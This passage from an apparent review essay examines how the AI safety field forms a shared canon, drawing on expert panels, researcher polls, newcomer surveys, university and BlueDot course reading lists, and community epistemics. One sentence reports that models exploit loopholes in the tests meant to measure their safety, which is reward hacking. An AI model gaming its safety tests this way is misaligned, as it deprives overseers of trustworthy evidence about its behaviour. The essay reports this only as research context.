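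Gekker and colleagues anticipate this problem. They recommend building on existing work and warn that standardising too early could suppress useful differences in approach. They propose a glossary that records competing definitions, workshops that document where research communities agree and disagree, and polls on how people use the terms. They also propose testing whether new definitions improve understanding, which few taxonomy papers do.

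They want these projects to separate confusion over words from real disagreement about ideas. For example, "AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from attackers or dealing with AI's effects on national security. Two people who use the term differently may find that they agree once they explain what they mean.

### Polls of researchers

In 2024, AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reported the views of about 125 alignment researchers. Respondents generally did not think that current research was on track to solve alignment before artificial general intelligence arrived, or that existing research agendas covered the plausible approaches well.

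Researchers in the poll had a clear order of preference among those agendas, though they were not confident that the approaches they favoured would work. They were most enthusiastic about testing models and about interpretability, and least enthusiastic about theoretical work. They also predicted one another's preferences accurately.

The researchers were less accurate about their colleagues' views on other subjects. They expected most of their colleagues to predict artificial general intelligence within five years, but most did not. They also overestimated how many saw safety and capabilities work as incompatible. An outsider who asked a few researchers what the field believed could therefore have got a confident but wrong answer.

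AE Studio recruited respondents through posts on two online forums, and about 60% had been involved in the field for less than two years. The company also favours neglected approaches to alignment, and the results seem to support that preference. The respondents' doubts about coverage are still informative, but they don't reveal which approaches were missing. The research directions they rated came from an existing online review of alignment agendas, so they could not rate any approach that the review omitted.

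The most recent poll, *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), concerns methods. It surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly through a conference that brings the two fields together. Respondents rated four scenarios, including human extinction and the loss of skills through reliance on AI. Technical, social and governance researchers largely agreed on how serious each risk was, although governance researchers thought the risks were closer.

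The researchers disagreed more about research methods. Those who focus on AI's social setting preferred studies with human participants to methods such as automated benchmarks, by an estimated 0.74 points on the rating scale. Technical researchers' preference was 0.32 points smaller. Both groups wanted more human studies than are currently done, but in interviews they disagreed about which of these studies produce valid evidence. Some technical researchers distrusted qualitative work, while others criticised their own field for reducing complicated harms to a single number.

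Disagreement about what counts as good evidence is easy to miss in a list of open problems. Two researchers may both list "measuring manipulation by AI" as a priority, but one might reject the only evidence the other finds convincing. The sample probably makes the field look more united than it is, because people who attend a joint conference are already interested in working across the divide. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the interviewees were also likely to be interested in human studies.

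### Problems in panels and in surveys

The six questions from 2025 can be compared with the 2026 Singapore priorities and the top-level categories of the eight research agendas and surveys published between 2016 and 2026. The matches are approximate.

| Open question | Related Singapore priority | Closest category in agendas and surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | Measuring how far AI automates AI research | None |
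| Risk thresholds | Agreed thresholds for each risk | None |
| Information for policymakers | Shared reporting of incidents | Governance |
| Assessing risks | Tests that work when a model recognises them | Assurance; monitoring |
| How models work | Honest, readable reasoning by models | Interpretability; explainability |
| Reliable behaviour | Specification, design and verification | Alignment; robustness |

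The technical questions match well. Surveys give less prominence to the other three, which depend on forecasting or on decisions by governments and companies. This probably reflects a difference in intended readers more than any disagreement, since officials need to know when a risk becomes unacceptable and doctoral students need problems to work on.

Some problems have also persisted for a decade. Amodei and colleagues listed reward hacking in 2016, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now exploit loopholes in the tests meant to measure their safety. The term "scalable oversight" has lasted too, but Bengio and colleagues use it in yet another sense, to mean having AI systems oversee other AI systems. This is one possible solution to the problem Amodei and colleagues described.

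Official documents can also use the same term differently. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" for the effects of widespread AI use, such as job losses. They note that the EU's AI Act uses the term for large-scale harm from general-purpose models. A model that helped someone build a biological weapon could pose a systemic risk under the Act, but Bengio and colleagues would class this as malicious use.

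The panels and surveys differ most on AI ethics. Bias has its own category in the survey by Yang and colleagues and its own section in the 2025 international report. The 2026 edition leaves it out, and none of the seven policy areas in the 2026 Singapore Consensus is about bias or fairness. A researcher who works on discrimination could agree with everything in both 2026 documents and still object that they omit the most important problem.

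### How much a panel's agreement proves

A sceptic could say that panels produce consensus by choosing who takes part and keeping the categories broad. The Singapore organisers decided whom to invite, limited the discussion to technical research and excluded AI policy, where disagreement is probably greater. They also highlighted research that competitors can share with little disadvantage, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. These choices made agreement easier, as did broad categories such as "risk assessment", which few safety researchers would oppose.

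Defenders can reply that the panels name their contributors, describe how they wrote the text and, in the case of the international report, record important disagreements. This makes them more open than most surveys, whose authors rarely explain how they chose their open problems. The objection is also easier to check, because anyone can look through the lists of names for missing groups.

Readers can't tell how many panel members hold each view. When the international report says that "some" experts consider loss of control implausible, this could mean three people or forty. The private ratings that Gekker and colleagues collected are more useful here, despite the small sample, because they show how much the experts disagreed about every project. The larger panels could do the same by asking members to rate each problem before the discussion and publishing the results.

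The panels also share members, so they are not fully independent of one another. Bengio chaired both editions of the international report, served on both Singapore committees and co-chairs the UN panel. Three of the other seven members of the 2025 Singapore committee were senior advisers to that year's international report. Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, two of the lead writers of the 2026 Singapore document, had also worked on both editions of the report. Agreement among these documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among panels that had never shared members or drafts.

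### Where panels get their lists

The panels draw on surveys as well as their members' opinions. The 2025 Singapore committee based its draft on the international report and on existing research frameworks, including work by Hendrycks, Ji, Slattery and Weidinger, who have each led a well-known agenda, survey or taxonomy. It also used frameworks from AI companies and government bodies. Hendrycks took part in both Singapore meetings, so he could help decide which problems from his own influential agenda entered the consensus.

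Survey papers may therefore influence what experts agree on by supplying the initial list of problems. Participants can add or remove items, but commenting on an existing list is easier than writing a new one. If a panel then endorses the same problems as the surveys it started from, the agreement is partly due to the method.

Gekker and colleagues started with interviews and mostly bypassed survey papers. Their list includes topics far from the usual survey headings, such as national deterrence and the sharing of classified intelligence. However, they also asked for practical projects in a narrower subject, so starting with interviews can't explain all of the difference.

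Later changes seem to be due more to events. The 2026 Singapore document attributes its new priorities to misuse, more capable open-weight models and the spread of AI agents. Survey papers on agents appeared in the same months, so the papers and the new priorities may both be responses to the same developments.

The Singapore organisers could clarify the role of surveys by publishing their first draft, with a source for each item, and the participants' changes to it. If most items came from surveys and were kept with little discussion, that would suggest surveys helped set the agenda. If participants rewrote much of the list, the final agreement would be better evidence of their own views.

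## What newcomers report about learning the field

Expert panels consist of established people, but most AI safety researchers are fairly new to the subject. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the number of people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. In October 2026, Dewi Erwan, a co-founder of the course provider BlueDot Impact, put the number at two to three thousand. What newcomers read first could therefore influence the vocabulary of much of the field.

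### A poll of learning resources

The most detailed evidence on what newcomers find useful is older than most of the surveys. In June and July 2022, Daniel Filan, who runs AXRP, a podcast about research on existential risk from AI, polled people about 24 alignment resources, including courses, books, newsletters, research agendas and conversations with researchers. Respondents picked the ones they had spent more than 30 minutes on and rated how useful each was from 0 to 4. They also rated how likely they were to recommend each one to a friend entering the field and to someone paid to do alignment research, from 0 (a probability of 0–20%) to 4 (80–100%).

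Filan received 139 entries with background data but only 99 with usable ratings, because a fault in the form ruined the answers of anyone who went back and changed a rating. Of the respondents, 68 were trying to move into technical alignment work and 30 already had paid jobs in it. The table shows each group's average recommendation scores.

| Resource | Professionals, to newcomers | Newcomers, to newcomers | Professionals, to peers |
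|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Fundamentals course | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.4 or lower |
| Rob Miles's videos | 3.4 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| *The Alignment Problem* (book) | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 or lower |
| AXRP | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Conversations with researchers | 2.8 or lower | 2.6 or lower | 3.7 |

Professionals and newcomers largely agreed on where a newcomer should start, but professionals recommended quite different things to one another. A shared introduction therefore doesn't necessarily mean that working researchers read the same literature.

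The poll can't be used to rank survey papers because its list included no general academic survey like the one Ji and colleagues posted more than a year later. The list did include two agendas, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", and both scored 2.5 or lower for usefulness across all respondents. The closest thing to a survey was an annual literature review that also compared charities, and it was not in any of the top-five lists that Filan published.

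The sample was also small and came from one community. The published totals imply that only about 21 newcomers rated the usefulness of the AGI Safety Fundamentals course. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible, helped design and promote the poll. Filan asked many other people to promote it too, because respondents who knew who was behind it might have rated the podcast too favorably.

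### Ways into the field

In 2025, 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders of AI safety organisations how job seekers could build their skills. According to its *Survey results*, the leaders mentioned BlueDot's courses most often, followed by the Talos Fellowship, then MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, and then three other fellowships. Several leaders thought that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could teach a skilled person enough about AI to get a job, except in technical research. The poll is therefore least informative about technical researchers, who are probably the main readers of survey papers.

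In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya describes a larger poll by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. In 2023, the funder asked 329 people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on global catastrophic risks to name the four biggest influences on their careers. Respondents wrote their own answers, so anyone could have named a survey paper.

| Influence | Share who named it |
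|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| MATS | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, online | 2% |

The published list includes influences named by as few as five people, but no survey papers. The figure for AGI Safety Fundamentals is low compared with Filan's result, but the two polls asked different questions, and people can learn the field from a course without having joined because of it. Some university groups also run the course, so their members may have credited the group instead.

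Coefficient Giving ran the poll partly to evaluate its own grants, and 60% of respondents named a programme or organisation that it funded. Asya works on the team that makes these grants and wants more people to work on such programmes. Neither fact explains why too few respondents mentioned survey papers for them to appear in the results, but people rarely change careers because of a literature review, even if they later learn a lot from one.

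Asya also asked people how they came to do work that Asya considered high-impact. The eight summaries mostly describe books, student groups, workshops and friends, and none mentions a survey paper. Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs Apollo Research, started after being given a copy of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in the first week of university. In an older set of interviews with eleven AI safety researchers, three named the same book as a major influence and three named writing by 80,000 Hours. Both groups include only people who stayed in the field, not those who read the same books and left.

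BlueDot Impact reports on its *Technical AI Safety* page that it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, that "100s" of them now work on making AI go well, and that its courses are the main entry point into the field. If "100s" means between 200 and 900, and the field has two to three thousand full-time workers, BlueDot's former students make up between 7% and 45% of it. Even near the bottom of that range, this is a large share for one provider, but it doesn't show that most people enter the field through BlueDot's courses.

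In a forum post indexed by *AI alignment fieldbuilding*, BlueDot co-founder Erwan reports that BlueDot's 2022 course raised the share of participants working on AI safety from 5% to 37%. Some of these people would have found such work anyway. Another co-founder concedes in *How educational courses help build fields* that students take the course because they are already interested, so nobody knows what they would have done without it.

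A course can do much of what a good survey paper is supposed to do, including change what someone works on. In *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a software engineer who had already done some reading describes discovering entire areas of the field and coming away with "a working map" of them. The unit on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, changed the engineer's project.

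### What the courses assign

Before 2020, the usual advice for people who wanted to learn about AI safety was to read everything on the AI Alignment Forum or talk to researchers. *How educational courses help build fields* describes a reading group in Cambridge that beginners kept leaving because they could not follow the discussion. Erwan and Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student, designed an introductory course for the group. When they moved it online during the pandemic, 230 people applied. Ngo compiled the readings for the resulting eight-week curriculum and maintained it. It became AGI Safety Fundamentals and later BlueDot's alignment course, and was the standard introduction to the field for many newcomers.

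BlueDot Impact's current course still relies on short explanations. The first five readings in *Unit 1* are explainers and articles, such as "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning".

University courses assign more academic work, but they don't seem to use general surveys of AI safety either. For the technical weeks of Princeton's *COS 598A* (2025), students choose from a long list of mostly individual papers, with some overviews of narrower subjects, such as open problems in mechanistic interpretability and in learning from human feedback. The reading list for Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) is also mainly individual papers, reports and blog posts. Only two of its titles contain the word "survey" or "review", and both are about the economics of ideas and growth. A more general university course that began in January 2026 does assign a broad survey, but as a history of AI-generated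 content.

Comparing the two lists is a direct way to check for a shared canon. Harvard's page gives 21 distinct readings for its weeks on training language models and on scheming and reward hacking. Four of them are also on Princeton's list, three on training models from human or AI feedback and one on goal misgeneralization. All four report original research. This is a modest overlap for two courses on the same subject in the same year, though Harvard lists no readings for several other weeks, and the courses had different emphases.

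Teachers also borrow material from one another. Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course for 2026–27, suggests a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, another programme's curriculum, and lecture notes from courses at Toronto, Cornell and Harvard. In *Call for suggestions*, forum users proposed readings for a university course, and one teacher offered items from an existing syllabus. A paper on one popular syllabus can spread to others even if no survey recommends it. Hendrycks's textbook also shows that one person can shape a field through an agenda, a book and a course list.

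Courses don't necessarily teach the same definitions. UMass Amherst's *CS 690S* is billed as a broad overview that doesn't adhere to any particular definition of alignment, and it has no textbook. Other courses divide the subject into *outer alignment* (giving a system the right goal in training) and *inner alignment* (making sure the system adopts that goal). MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the curriculum of a student group at MIT, gives each its own week. Princeton's list includes an article whose title is a warning that people often confuse the two when they classify failures. None of the eight overviews compared earlier uses this pair as top-level categories, so someone who learned the field from MAIA's course would have to map these terms onto other categories before using any of those overviews.

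The published literature may have been hard to teach from. *About This Course*, the introduction to a 2024 graduate course on alignment, promises research papers where possible and lectures on topics that nobody had yet organised in a way AI researchers could follow. Most of those topics had never been part of such a course. Ji and colleagues had posted their survey only a few months earlier. It could have made the work easier for later teachers, but the Princeton and Harvard lists suggest they still preferred original papers. This makes sense in a graduate seminar, where students are supposed to practise criticising evidence as well as learn the findings.

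### Students and researchers outside the forums

Academics may have more use for survey papers than forum readers do. In early 2021 AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field, asked interested academics and industry professionals what would help them. The academics were much more interested in reading lists, overviews and project ideas. Hobbhahn discussed AI safety with more than 100 academics and found that papers already accepted in the academic community made good starting points. These are reasons to expect demand for surveys, but neither source shows which ones people read.

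Many researchers have not learned the forum community's canon. Vael Gates interviewed nearly 100 AI researchers and found that only 39% had heard of AI alignment. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that most of its 111 experts, two-thirds of them academics, were unfamiliar with *instrumental convergence*, the idea that systems with very different final goals would seek similar means, such as resources. AI safety researchers widely accept this idea, but they were in turn less familiar with some standard machine learning concepts.

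Students' own reports are scarce. Chooi, Siwek and Wang, undergraduates at Harvard and MIT, explain in a class blog why they took the Harvard course. Chooi, who already helped run Harvard's student safety group, wanted a more comprehensive view of the subject, including important threats Chooi might have overlooked. Siwek wanted a more academic perspective after reading *The Alignment Problem* over the summer. Both had some knowledge of the subject before taking the course, and neither mentions learning it from a survey.

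Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Prompting*, polled students after a seven-week course at a Japanese university. Nineteen of the 35 replied, and 84% of those felt they had at least somewhat achieved the course's aims in ethical and safety reasoning. The questions covered what students felt they had learned and how satisfied they were, but not which readings they had learned from. Out-of-class work included suggested articles and blogs, so even this graduate course did not rely on academic writing alone.

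Tan and colleagues also looked at university courses outside Japan, which typically combine machine learning, safety concepts such as robustness and alignment, and practice in testing models. Publicly described courses in Japan put more weight on ethics and responsible use of AI, and less on technical testing. The researchers call their selection illustrative, so it can't support a firm comparison between countries. But if the difference is real, students may learn one side of the divide between safety and ethics before they have read enough to choose between them.

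### How a community passes on its ideas

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) explain why people who enter the field through forums and student groups tend to have so much in common. They study what they call the AI safety epistemic community, meaning people with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Their opening example is a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows online debates and decides to work on AI risk. The student then takes a job building language models and, in the evenings, reads safety papers posted to the same forums.

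Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre where Ahmed presented the research, lists four places where the community develops and spreads its ideas:

- career advice and web forums;
- forecasts about AI;
- research papers;
- prize competitions.

Forecasts, advisers, forums and prizes reinforce one another. A forecast that powerful AI is near makes a career in safety seem more urgent. An adviser can then point a newcomer to a forum, where they will find papers and perhaps a prize for solving a problem the organisers consider important. A single adviser can reach many people. Kasewa, in *Sudhanshu Kasewa's quick takes*, reports having spoken to about 1,400 people as an adviser at 80,000 Hours.

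Research papers are only one of the four routes, and Ahmed and colleagues do not treat surveys separately from other papers. They also chose not to examine the AI ethics community in depth, so their account cannot show whether AI safety is unusually close-knit. Other fields also have pressures towards conformity. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the editors of a journal issue on AI and power as arguing that a small group of industrialists constrains what people can say in mainstream computer science publications.

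Polls, course lists and Ahmed's account fit the view that courses and mentors do more than survey papers to set the canon for people who enter through this community. This evidence is reasonably strong on who recruits them and what they read first, but much weaker on what they read next. Someone who began with a BlueDot course could easily turn to a survey when writing the background section of a first paper, and neither a career poll nor a syllabus would record it.

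People also can't report influences they never noticed. A lecturer may base a course's structure on a survey paper without assigning it, and the students will credit the lecturer. A vivid conversation at a workshop is also easier to recall years later than a table in a long paper. Self-reports therefore probably understate the influence of survey papers, but nobody has estimated by how much.

A better test would be to ask new researchers to define alignment, list its main open problems and name its most important papers, then compare their answers by route into the field. Programmes with more suitable applicants than places could admit some by lottery, so that interest in the subject would not explain differences in the answers. MATS may be a candidate, since its applications have risen about 20-fold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*.

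### One curriculum or many

If many people enter the field through the same course, they may all overlook the same things. A guide for new alignment researchers, last updated in February 2023, warns that a popular curriculum might lead its readers to think like everyone else when the field needs new ideas. It still recommends AGI Safety Fundamentals, but suggests finishing the readings in one to four weeks instead of eight. It also advises newcomers to spend a week or two on their own research before talking much to others.

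The worry is more serious when groups copy curricula. TAISI, a student group in Toronto, describes its autumn 2025 curriculum as almost a copy of BlueDot's. Members of such groups may also learn conclusions without the reasons for them. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* describes people who skim the readings, or notice that they are confused, and leave believing the conclusions anyway. They would then agree with those conclusions in polls without understanding them well.

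Errors that spread this way could last a long time if few people check results. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. The sample is tiny and only one person coded it, but the result gives some reason to doubt that the field would quickly catch a mistake in its standard readings.

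*How educational courses help build fields* argues for giving newcomers a common starting point. Before the course existed, newcomers each spent a lot of time piecing together their own picture of the field from unsorted posts, and experienced researchers had to keep explaining the same basics. People who share a framework can talk to one another and build on earlier work. They can also criticise the framework, which is difficult when nobody has written it down. The BlueDot co-founder thinks total consensus on a curriculum is impossible and unnecessary.

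A reader's reply to the same post shows how much a curriculum's editors can influence what newcomers learn. BlueDot had dropped *agent foundations*, the theoretical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. The reader thought this was reasonable, partly because the work seemed less urgent if powerful AI was close, but considered starting a separate course so that people could still learn it. Someone who took only the newer version of BlueDot's course might not know that the topic had ever been central.

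Students who are assigned the same readings need not come away with the same opinions. *Unit 1* of a follow-up course from BlueDot Impact pairs a pessimistic essay by Yudkowsky with another researcher's list of agreements and disagreements. At Princeton, two students defend a paper, two attack it, and the class votes before and after the debate. These methods should discourage passive agreement, though no known study has compared the views of people who took different courses. Researchers who attempt one could take a precaution from *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews about AI risk in which the interviewer asked people to give their own views and avoid deferring to others.

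Debate within a course does less to inform newcomers about work that isn't on the reading list. Transformer reports that researchers in natural language processing, the older study of how computers handle language, complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. It also says that a small group of donors with ties to effective altruism funds many of the training programmes, and that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving. The complaint comes from one side of a rivalry and includes no count of the duplicated work. But if it is accurate, the duplication is a clear case of fragmentation. A common curriculum can make it easier for the people who take it to communicate with each other and still leave them unable to find what others have already done.
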